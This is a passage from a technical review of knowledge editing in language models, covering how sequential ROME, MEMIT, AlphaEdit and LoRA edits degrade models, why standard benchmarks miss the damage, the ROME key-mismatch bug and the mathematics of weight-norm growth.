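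A ruined model can even score higher on a test than it did before editing. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hate speech, Llama-2-7B rose from 42.8% to 49.8% after 100 ROME edits, although it could no longer answer MMLU questions. Several other ruined models scored either 43.33% or 56.67%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if some models labelled every statement as hateful and others labelled none.

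### When tasks disagree

Li and colleagues found that editing harms different abilities roughly equally, but later results contradict this. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) inserted medical facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 100 sequential MEMIT edits, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 1.1% on GSM8K, but only from 80.4% to 77.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

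AlphaEdit left both scores almost unchanged, but accuracy on MMLU's medical subjects dropped by 28.3%. Tests can therefore miss damage close to the edited facts if they cover only distant subjects.

Stable GLUE scores can also miss damage. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tracked five GLUE tasks over up to 30,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models edited with UltraEdit, RLEdit or the paper's own StableEdit largely kept their scores, while those edited with other methods degraded quickly. In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, however, UltraEdit changed many of the model's answers to unrelated factual questions, which GLUE does not test.

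### Damage that MMLU does not show

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested an ability that none of these suites cover. Many deployed models receive documents from a search system along with each question and have to choose between what a document states and what they learned in training. Anand examined whether a thousand edits change how a model makes this choice about unedited facts.

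The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edits came from CounterFact. Anand used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights. LoRA had an aggressive and a gentle setting. The main test used 174 facts about subjects that did not appear in the edits, all of which the unedited model answered confidently and correctly. For each question q and passage c, Anand calculated the log-odds

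M(q, c) = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

Here y_mem is the answer the unedited model gives from memory, and y_alt is a competing answer. If M is 3, the model assigns the competing answer about 20 times the probability of the remembered one. The passage either matched the remembered answer, gave the competing answer as a genuine update, stated it as a plain false claim, or supported it with an unfounded appeal to authority.

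In a pilot run with LoRA, the standard deviation of this measure across facts fell from 12.08 to 5.56 for the plain false claims, meaning the model responded to different facts more uniformly. The average shifted by only −2.70, compared with −6.06 for the median, because increases for some facts partly offset decreases for others.

A narrower spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also tested whether confidence still separated right decisions from wrong ones. The test ranks decisions by the absolute size of M and lets the model answer only the most confident ones. Coverage is the share it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve of risk against coverage should be small. Suppose a model gets one of four decisions wrong, so its accuracy is 75% whichever one it misses. If it misses its least confident decision, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 as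 coverage grows, an average of 0.06. If it misses its most confident one, the risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of 0.52.

Because any change to the weights might do some harm, Anand added random noise to the same layers as a control, matched in size to the editor's weight changes. In a separate series of runs, Anand used five increasing levels of noise to show how general damage affects the risk-coverage area. The table gives the results for Qwen after 1,000 edits, with the spread measured on plain false claims.

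| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread relative to unedited model | Rise in risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.23 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

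Gentle LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but it raised the risk-coverage area about 20 times as much as matched noise did. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Both gentle LoRA and MEMIT made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right, but gentle LoRA made the model rely more on its memory, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage.

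General damage does not seem to explain this. Noise that cut MMLU to 37.25% raised the area by 0.088, less than MEMIT did with MMLU at 60.5%. The argument is stronger for MEMIT, whose perplexity hardly rose, than for gentle LoRA, whose perplexity of 28.96 was above the 25.97 reached with the strongest noise.

Anand then tested the models with real retrieval. Each question had a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, mixed with 600 irrelevant documents. A search system retrieved three documents per question, and every model received the same three. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with gentle LoRA, 45.4% with MEMIT and 2.9% with AlphaEdit.

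After 1,000 edits, three of the five pairings of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), and MEMIT (24.25%) and aggressive LoRA (21.25%) on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. The collapse depended on the order of the edits and the batch size. AlphaEdit scored 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75% on MMLU with three orders of the same edits, and 57.5% with batches of 200.

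Perplexity would not have reliably identified the ruined models either. Aggressive LoRA on Qwen had a higher perplexity than AlphaEdit but more than twice its MMLU score. In a control run, Anand shuffled the answers among the facts and used MEMIT to write them into the model. MMLU fell to 28.25%, although perplexity was only 14.65. A credible evaluation therefore needs several measures, including a test of the abilities the model's intended use requires.

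Anand states several limits:

- The log-odds measure ranks damaged models better than it predicts individual failures. After editing, it helped to predict which retrieval answers would fail with gentle LoRA, but not with MEMIT.
- On Mistral, the rise in risk-coverage area with gentle LoRA varied from 0.047 to 0.149 depending on the order of the edits.
- The check on zsRE used only 66 facts.
- Every question in the retrieval test came with conflicting documents, which makes it a stress test and not a sample of normal use.
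- MEMIT and AlphaEdit estimated the matrix C from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, so their settings were not entirely the published ones.

As another control, Anand trained aggressive LoRA on shuffled answers. After 100 edits, this narrowed the spread just as much as training on the unshuffled answers, so Anand treats the narrowing as a side effect of fine-tuning. Anand lists no such control for gentle LoRA, which leaves the cause partly open.

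### Noise from small tests and prompt formats

Anand's MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of 400 questions. At that size, a score near 63% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The identical scores before and after gentle LoRA mean the model got the same number of questions right, but not necessarily the same ones. One damaged model scored higher than the original, reaching 66.5% after 100 aggressive LoRA edits.

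*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses only 200 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with about 0.4 points for the 14,079 questions Li and colleagues used. The smaller sample is enough to show that most editing methods reduce models to near-random scores within 10,000 edits, but not to detect a loss of two or three points. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) also uses a large test, with 500 questions sampled for each MMLU subject, and replaces the usual locality score with general ability tests like this one.

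Splitting a test into small groups can also distort the score. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, GPT-J's accuracy on GLUE's paraphrase task was 68.4% with MEMIT batches of either 1 or 512 edits, but its F1 rose from 68.4% with batches of 1 to 80.9% with batches of 512. The study divided the test questions among the edited models, so the rise probably comes from averaging F1 over groups of different sizes.

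The same study shows why Gupta and colleagues put solved examples in their GLUE prompts. Without solved examples, the unedited GPT-J scored 51.7% on the sentiment task, barely better than guessing, and 51.8% after a batch of 2,048 MEMIT edits, so the task could not be used to detect damage. The score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, did fall slightly, from 68.3% to 66.8%.

When the prompt includes solved examples, the score also depends on how well the model learns from them, an ability that editing may harm separately. *MetaKE* therefore tests edited models both with and without examples.

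## Single edits that break a model

Gupta and colleagues call a single edit that ruins a model a "disabling edit". Some ROME edits did this in their test on an unedited model. On average, disabling edits changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did (3.339 × 10⁻⁴ versus 8.156 × 10⁻⁷, measured as the length of the weight change divided by the number of neurons in the layer). The disabling edits still inserted their facts successfully, so a test of edit success alone would not have revealed the damage.

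MEMIT's collapses did not reproduce in that test, so they depended on earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that MEMIT is more robust because it spreads each change over several layers.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, found both sudden and cumulative damage in the same ROME runs. They applied 1,024 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and tracked the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of the overall size of its entries. The norm rose slowly, with occasional sudden jumps. The same facts caused jumps when the edits were reordered, in informal tests, and when each was applied alone to an unedited model. When Hu and colleagues removed these facts and repeated the run, the jumps disappeared but the slow rise continued, so ROME does cumulative damage even without disabling edits.

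### Searching CounterFact for facts that break models

To find out how common such facts are, researchers have to edit a fresh copy of the model with each fact and test the result, which is slow with a full benchmark. In their *Butterfly Effect* study, Yang and colleagues used perplexity as a faster check. They collected 10,000 English sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other web text, screened the edited models on a subset of 50, and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. Even with this shortcut, testing four editors on three models and two datasets took about 43 days on one A100 GPU.

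With ROME, single CounterFact edits caused collapse in all three models. Of the dataset's 21,919 facts, 77 broke GPT-2 XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke Llama-2-7B. The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000 and cut its LAMBADA accuracy from 44.6% to zero. ROME edits to GPT-J with zsRE facts caused no collapse. KN, tested separately on the first thousand CounterFact facts, also broke models frequently.

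These counts fit the forgetting study, in which ROME broke models after between about 100 and 1,000 edits. About one edit in 260 breaks GPT-J and one in 285 breaks GPT-2 XL, so a random sequence of edits should break either model after a few hundred edits on average. Only 2 or 3% of sequences would get past 1,000 edits without breaking the model.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of a harmful fact is usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "France is a part of the" or "iPhone, produced by". In Llama-2-7B, the subject is usually a name that ends in a period, such as "Josiah Quincy, Jr." Yang and colleagues merged the three models' lists into a set of 107 different facts called HardCF.

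They then wrote all 107 into each model in sequence, and did the same with 107 ordinary CounterFact facts. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 37.25 before editing, and the table gives its final value.

| Editor | 107 ordinary facts | 107 HardCF facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

Fine-tuning and MEND broke the model with either set of facts. HardCF includes facts that break Llama-2-7B when edited alone, so ROME's failure on it is unsurprising. MEMIT's failure is harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues chose the facts for their effect under ROME.

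Nearly every combination of editor and model collapsed within 60 HardCF edits. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 269, which is below the threshold for collapse.

ROME did almost no harm with the ordinary facts, whereas Li and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored almost zero on MMLU after 100 ROME edits. Disabling edits are unlikely to explain the difference, because CounterFact has only 21 facts whose edits disable the model, and a random set of 100 would include at least one of them about 9% of the time. Differences in software or settings are a more likely cause.

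Yang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to produce more facts of the harmful kind. They gave it 30 hard cases as examples and, for each request, ten one-word subjects from a list of about 400. This produced 1,392 different false statements, such as "France is famous for the Pyramids". They wrote each one into a fresh GPT-2 XL with ROME and kept the 469 that raised perplexity above 1,000 as a dataset called HardEdit. Applying these facts in sequence also broke nearly every combination of editor and model. The exception was again MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where perplexity peaked at 545 but only about 1.3% of the edits succeeded. Because of this filtering, HardEdit mainly contains facts that expose a weakness of ROME on one model.

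### Two keys in one formula

Two groups independently traced ROME's disabling edits to its software: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The published formula uses a single key k, the average of the subject's keys after various short random texts. The original code uses k in some places and a different key in others. This second key, here called u, comes from the plain prompt with no text in front. The code therefore computes

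W′ = W + (v′ − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹u)

With k in both places, the denominator would be kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive and small only if k is small. With two different keys, the denominator measures how much they overlap, so it can be close to zero even when both keys are large. Dividing by it then produces a huge update.

The 2 × 2 example from the first section shows the effect. W returns every key unchanged, C is the identity, k is (2, 1) and the target v′ is (2, 6). If the formula uses k throughout, the denominator is 5 and the second row of W changes from (0, 1) to (2, 2). A slight mismatch makes little difference. If u is (2, 0.9), the denominator is 4.9 and the second row becomes (2.08, 2.04).

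Now let u be (1, −1.9), which is almost perpendicular to k. The denominator is 2·1 + 1·(−1.9) = 0.1, and the gap v′ − Wu is (1, 7.9). Multiplying the gap by the row (2, 1) and dividing by 0.1 gives a change with rows (20, 10) and (158, 79). This change is about 80 times as large as the one when the keys match. The new matrix has rows (21, 10) and (158, 80).

This matrix still returns exactly (2, 6) for u, because the small denominator cancels. Edits that disable a model therefore pass the test of edit success, which uses the plain prompt and so the key u. The outputs for other keys are far from correct. The matrix returns (21, 158) for the key (1, 0), which W left unchanged, and (52, 396) for k.

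Measurements on real models show the same imbalance. In *Understanding the Collapse*, Yang and colleagues compared the HardCF facts with 1,000 ordinary ones. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the facts that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary facts. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2-7B. For the facts that broke the model, the numerator was only about twice as large in the two GPT models, and it was smaller in Llama-2-7B.

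### Why the first token matters

For most facts, u and k are similar enough that the mistake does no harm. They differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because u is then the key of the first token in the text. In these models, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, so u here depends only on the subject token, while ROME computes k with other text before the subject.

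First tokens also have unusually similar keys. Yang and colleagues measured the average distance of keys from their common centre in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits. It was 0.578 for first tokens and 13.895 for later ones.

Several tests link this oddity to the collapses:

- First tokens in ordinary prompts have the same unusual keys, so editing does not cause them.
- Random text in front of the harmful prompts makes their keys look normal.
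- Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B automatically add a special start token to every text, so the subject never comes first. They survive the edits that break the GPT models, but collapse if the researchers remove the start token.
- In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can draw on all the others, first tokens do not stand out.

The signal that tells a model each token's position is only part of the cause. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced the average perplexity after harmful edits to GPT-2 XL from about 19,900 to 1,400, but it gave no real protection in GPT-J or Llama-2-7B.

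Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that early layers in Llama and Qwen models give a few tokens extreme values, which persist through the middle layers and make those tokens' internal vectors nearly constant. This might be related to the uniform first-token keys, but the study did not cover editing, and Yang and colleagues did not find the same clustering of first-token keys in the Llama models.

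In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) checked the explanation on GPT-2 XL with three facts that earlier studies had not used. Editing the model to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the prompt's first token, raised perplexity about 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the update each differed from normal values by three orders of magnitude. An edit about Sri Lanka did no such damage, since the name opens the prompt but has more than one token. Neither did an edit to "The capital of Germany is", where the subject is one token but comes later.

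Hu and colleagues blame the choice of layer instead. For the facts behind the jumps, causal tracing pointed to the first five layers of GPT-2 XL, but ROME edits layer 17. Their editor, WilKE, chooses a layer for each fact, favouring layers where the required change is small relative to the strength of the subject's key. After 1,024 edits on GPT-2 XL, WilKE had an overall score of 19.3, and the next best editor, MEMIT, had 13.2. On GPT-J, WilKE scored 14.6 and ROME scored 8.7.

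The two explanations may be compatible. Yang and colleagues found that first-token keys in GPT-2 XL become unusually uniform only after layer 8, so editing an earlier layer might also avoid the mismatch. The key mismatch is the better-supported cause, because correcting it prevents the collapse without changing the layer. But it may not explain every collapse, because two of the 11 facts that Hu and colleagues list for GPT-2 XL, about the town of Kalajoki and the skier Thorleif Haug, do not have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt.

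### What the correction achieved

*Rebuilding ROME* presents two corrected versions of ROME. R-ROME uses the averaged key k throughout, as in the published formula, and p-ROME uses the plain key u throughout. Gupta and colleagues tested both on GPT-J with 5,000 CounterFact facts, first as single edits and then in sequence. The table gives each version's scores on the usual two-answer comparison, where a broken model gets about 50%.

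| Version and schedule | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| R-ROME, single edits | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| P-ROME, single edits | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Original ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| R-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| P-ROME, 5,000 in sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

In the sequential run, GPT-J lost its ability to do GLUE tasks almost immediately with the original code. R-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, and the model did not suddenly collapse.

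Yang and colleagues made the same correction as R-ROME and tested it on the harmful facts. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any of these single edits fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. In Llama-2-7B, it fell from about 10,600 to 33.2, almost exactly the original value. So the correction also works for the names ending in a period, but Yang and colleagues did not establish why those names cause problems.

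But the corrected edits often failed to insert the harmful facts, with edit success of only 5.2% in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama-2-7B. In the small example, the corrected matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 2) and returns (1, −1.8) for the key u = (1, −1.9). That is almost the same output as before the edit, because the new value is stored under the key k, but the plain prompt produces u. This failure barely affects averages over all of CounterFact, since such facts make up less than 0.4% of the dataset.

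Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by putting random text in front of these prompts when they tested the model. Edit success rose to 100% in both GPT models and 91.3% in Llama-2-7B, but generalization remained between 17% and 33%. This fix also requires users to add text to the prompt.

Results labelled "ROME" can still be affected by the original fault. EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, offers both the original version and R-ROME. In 2026, Benz and colleagues reproduced the collapse with the original version, and their measurements for the China edit returned to normal when they used R-ROME.

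The correction does not stop the gradual decline. R-ROME's locality on GPT-J was 80.6% for single edits but 59.5% after 5,000 sequential edits, not far above the score of a broken model. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that general ability still declines and updates keep growing over long runs, and describes this as an inherent limitation of ROME.

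## Measuring weights and activations inside edited models

ROME's updates keep growing over long runs even with the corrected code, and other locate-then-edit methods also enlarge the matrices they edit. Researchers usually measure this growth with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the 2 × 2 example from the first section, the original matrix has a norm of 1.41 and the edit raises it to 3.

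In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta and colleagues tracked this norm while writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B, in 100 updates of 100 facts each. They compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which both changed the second feed-forward matrix in layers 4 to 8. The norms of these matrices grew with every update, reaching more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. The matching matrices in the other layers kept their norms because neither editor changes them, so the edited layers ended up out of proportion to the rest of the model.

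### How much the weights grow

GPT-J's weights grew even more. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports that the norm of the model's layer 3 matrix rose from 105.5 to 5,590 after 2,000 MEMIT edits and to 20,947 after 10,000, almost 200 times the original. The sum of the entries' absolute values rose less than sixfold over the same run. The norm squares each entry, which makes large entries count for more, so a small fraction of the matrix's 67 million entries must account for most of its growth.

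Gupta and colleagues write that the norm never fell or stayed level in their runs. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time, recorded the norm after each edit, and found that it sometimes dropped sharply and that it oscillated strongly in GPT-J. Updates of 100 facts may smooth out such swings. The overall trend was still upward in both studies. Mathematically, an edit doesn't have to increase the norm. In the 2 × 2 example, the second edit lowers it from 3 to 2.45 by shrinking an entry that the first edit had enlarged.

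Some editors increase weight norms far less. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, which recomputes the edited matrix from the original weights, increased the norms of Qwen3-8B's five edited layers by 4 to 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits. Over the same range, MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and accuracy on GLUE's sentiment task fell from 83.0% to 81.5%.

The norm is also an incomplete measure, since two very different matrices can have the same norm. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded two other norms. The norm of W′ − W measures the distance from the original matrix, and the norm of (W′ − W)K₀ measures how far the outputs for ordinary keys have moved. The batch-equivalent editor had the lowest values on both.

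### One large term in a sum

Larger weights matter because of how a transformer combines the work of its layers. Each attention block and each feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. For a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3-8B, the vector at the end of the stack is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

Here e is the vector for the input token, aᵢ is the output of the attention block in layer i, and mᵢ is the output of the feed-forward block in that layer. The model then rescales h to a standard size and uses the result to predict the next token. Because of this rescaling, each term's relative size matters more than its absolute size.

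Suppose the sum has two terms, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which becomes about (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length 1, so both terms contribute equally. If the first term grows tenfold, the sum is (10, 1), which rescales to about (0.995, 0.100). The second term's contribution has fallen from 0.71 to 0.10, although the term itself has not changed.

The same happens with any two vectors a and b. If a grows by a factor k, the squared length of the sum is

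‖ka + b‖² = k²‖a‖² + 2k(a·b) + ‖b‖²

The first term grows with the square of k, so it eventually outweighs the other two. The sum points more and more in the direction of a, and the cosine of the angle between them approaches 1. When there are many terms, b is the sum of all the others.

Gupta and colleagues ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3-8B before and after the 10,000 edits. They divided the norm of each block's output by the sum of the norms for all 64 blocks. An even split would give each block about 1.6%. The feed-forward block in layer 8 had 1% of the total before editing, 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% after editing with MEMIT. The five layers that MEMIT edited had 85% together.

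These shares do not account for direction. Two large outputs that point in opposite directions would each have a large share but cancel in the sum, so an 85% share of the total norm does not mean that the edited layers determine 85% of the final vector.

### Does dominance make edits succeed?

Gupta and colleagues call this effect "importance hacking". In their view, locate-then-edit methods succeed partly through a shortcut in which the edited layers' outputs grow and override what the rest of the model contributes, so the model gives the new answer. They hypothesize that this dominance also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks, because it can no longer use the information it needs from its other layers.

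The measurements support the explanation of the damage better than the explanation of edit success. An edit needs a strong output only for its own subject, but the edited layers also dominated on ordinary Wikipedia text. The most dominant layers also did not retain the most edits. After the 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's edit success was 49.7% on the two-answer comparison, about what a broken model gets, while AlphaEdit reached 72.7% although its edited layers had far smaller shares. Dominance may have helped MEMIT earlier in the run, but the reported shares come from the end of it.

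Edits can also succeed without inflating the weights, at least in Qwen3-8B, where the batch-equivalent editor retained most of its 10,000 edits with little weight growth.

### Unusually confident answers

Gupta and colleagues also compared the probabilities that models assign to edited facts and to facts learned in training. They wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts into each model one at a time and averaged the probability of the new answer. For comparison, they averaged the probability that unedited models gave to correct answers.

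| Facts | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Edited with EMMET | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The high values come from the gradient-descent search for the target value v′. The search minimizes the average of −log P for the new answer over several contexts. This loss is 0.69 when the answer has a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99, so the search can keep lowering it long after the new answer has become the most probable. Unlike EMMET, MEMIT does not have to reach this target exactly, which may explain its lower values.

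Gupta and colleagues call this overfitting and suggest that it contributes to the loss of general ability. This is plausible, because these methods change the weights in proportion to the gap between the target and the current output, and a longer search can widen that gap. But a high probability is not harmful in itself. Unedited models may assign correct answers a lower probability partly because a sentence can continue in several acceptable ways, while the editor optimises for one wording.

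Confidence also doesn't explain the differences between editors. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit produced almost the same confidence, but the weights grew more than tenfold with one and only twofold with the other. EMMET produced the most confident answers and had the highest edit success of the three after 10,000 edits, at 85.0%. Gupta and colleagues also tried a better test, which is to stop the search earlier while keeping the editor the same.

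### Larger weights, smaller activations

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to show the opposite. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits each to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. The edited weights grew with all four editors. But when they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2 XL after ROME edits, the model's activations had shrunk. The norm of the residual stream was unchanged before layer 17, the only layer ROME edits in this model, and lower than the original after it. At layer 40, it was about half the original after 2,000 edits.

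The two studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing* | *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | GPT-2 XL |
| Editor | MEMIT and AlphaEdit | ROME |
| Edited layers | 4 to 8 | 17 |
| Number of edits | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Quantity measured | Each block's share of the summed output norms | Norm of the running total after each layer |
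| Result | Shares of edited layers rose | Norm fell after the edited layer |

The findings can both be true because they are about different quantities. Suppose the norms of all the blocks' outputs add up to 100, and the edited block contributes 2. If its output grows to 10 while the others shrink from 98 to 40, the total halves, but the edited block's share rises from 2% to 20%. Gupta and colleagues reconcile their results by explaining that the edited layers' outputs grow while those of later layers shrink. The choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the edited layers' shares were also higher in GPT-2 XL when the team tested it with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET.

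The outputs of later layers could shrink because each block rescales its input before using it, so a longer vector in the residual stream does not by itself produce a larger output in later blocks. If one edited layer dominates the input, a later block may also receive a vector unlike those in its training and produce a weak output. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

A weight matrix can grow without its outputs for ordinary text growing as much, because ROME uses the matrix C to steer its changes toward directions that such text seldom uses.

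If the GPT-2 XL run used ROME's original code, it almost certainly included at least one disabling edit. The halved norm at 2,000 edits may therefore have been measured in a model that had already failed.

### Activations that move elsewhere

Activations can change direction as well as length. Gupta and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unedited GPT-2 XL to tell which of two layers a vector came from. The classifiers were almost always right on that model, but on the edited model they began to fail just after layer 17, and after 2,000 edits they often assigned vectors to the wrong layer. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the edited model's activations occupy a different region of the space. However, shorter vectors could explain part of this result, because these classifiers can use a vector's length as well as its direction.

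In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, Liu and colleagues examined the edited layer's activations on 1,000 factual prompts not among the edits. As MEMIT edits accumulated, the average activation moved away from its original position and the activations spread out. Both changes were much larger after 500 edits than after 100. In the same study, MEMIT's scores on Llama-3-8B collapsed at about 400 edits, so the measurement at 500 was probably taken after the model had already broken down.

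An edit has to shift the activations for its own prompt to change the model's response. *FisherEdit* (2026) separates this necessary shift from unwanted ones by measuring how far an edit moves the activations for the edited prompt and for ten neighbourhood prompts. The paper compares its own editor, also called FisherEdit, with AlphaEdit on the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. FisherEdit shifted activations clearly less at layer 4, the first edited layer. Its advantage was smaller at layer 8, the last edited layer, where the incoming activations already include the effects of the earlier changes.

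### Growth and damage at the same time

Weight growth and damage often appear together. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues tested a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits. The weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, and the edit scores and accuracy on the sentiment task fell sharply at about the same point. The *Norm Anchors* experiments also found that edit success declined as the norm rose, in both Llama-3-8B and GPT-J.

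Growth and damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, so this does not show that growth causes the damage. The measurements are also too coarse to show which comes first. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing* tested general ability only once every 1,000 edits, with 100 questions per task, and the weight curves in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* have one value for every 400 edits.

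Damage could also make the weights grow. Once a model's activations become abnormal, the gap between its current output and the desired one may widen, which makes later updates larger. Liu and colleagues note that keys and gaps can grow along with the weights as a model nears collapse. *Norm Anchors* describes a loop in which larger weights produce larger target values, which in turn produce larger weights.

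The same amount of growth does not always do the same harm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* examined Llama-2-7B after three kinds of ordinary training on programming data: continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning and LoRA. The norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices rose in all three cases without harming performance. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this growth was harmless because all the matrices grew together, whereas editing enlarges only a few. The direction of the weight change also matters. *Spectral Characterization* found that random changes of equal norm could do severe or negligible damage to Llama-3-8B. Stronger evidence that growth causes the damage must come from experiments that restrain the growth and check whether the damage also decreases, as Gupta and colleagues did with an editor called ENCORE.

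## The mathematics of weight growth

The formula for an edit also determines how much the edit changes the matrix's norm. *Norm Anchors* (Liu and colleagues) calculates this change for a single edit and argues that repeated edits make the norm grow exponentially. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues, a different group) proves that the norm grows at most in proportion to the number of edits. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about how large the requested changes become.

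### What one edit does to the norm

Let v = Wk be the output for the subject's key before the edit, and let v′ be the target. If C is the identity, ROME's edit is

W′ = W + (v′ − v)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The squared norm then changes as follows:

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²) / ‖k‖²

To prove this, write δ for v′ − v and expand the squared norm of W + δkᵀ/‖k‖². The result is ‖W‖², plus the squared norm of the update, plus twice the sum of the products of matching entries in W and the update. The squared norm of a column times a row is the product of their squared lengths, so the second term is ‖δ‖²/‖k‖². The products of matching entries in W and δkᵀ sum to δᵀWk, which equals δ·v because Wk = v, so the third term is 2(δ·v)/‖k‖². The squared norm of W therefore changes by (‖δ‖² + 2δ·v)/‖k‖². Since v′ = v + δ, the numerator equals ‖v′‖² − ‖v‖².

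To check the lemma by hand, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v′ = (0, 2). The old output is (1, 0), so δ is (−1, 2) and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The squared norm rises from 2 to 4 + 1 = 5, which matches the lemma's increase of (4 − 1)/1 = 3.

It also accounts for the two edits in the earlier example. Changing the output for (2, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 6) adds (40 − 5)/5 = 7 to the squared norm, raising it from 2 to 9. The second edit replaces the output (1, 2) with the shorter (1, 1) and lowers the squared norm by 3. So the norm rises exactly when the target is longer than the output it replaces.

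The change in the norm depends only on the lengths of v and v′, so an edit that replaced v with −v would reverse the model's output for that key without changing the norm.

The lemma also covers MEMIT when it edits one fact at a time with C set to the identity matrix. MEMIT moves the output only part of the way to the target, so v′ must be the edited matrix's actual output.

For any other C, a similar lemma holds for a different quantity. Liu and colleagues prove it for the matrix WC^½, whose squared norm equals ‖WK‖², where K again holds the keys from ordinary text:

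‖W′K‖² = ‖WK‖² + (‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

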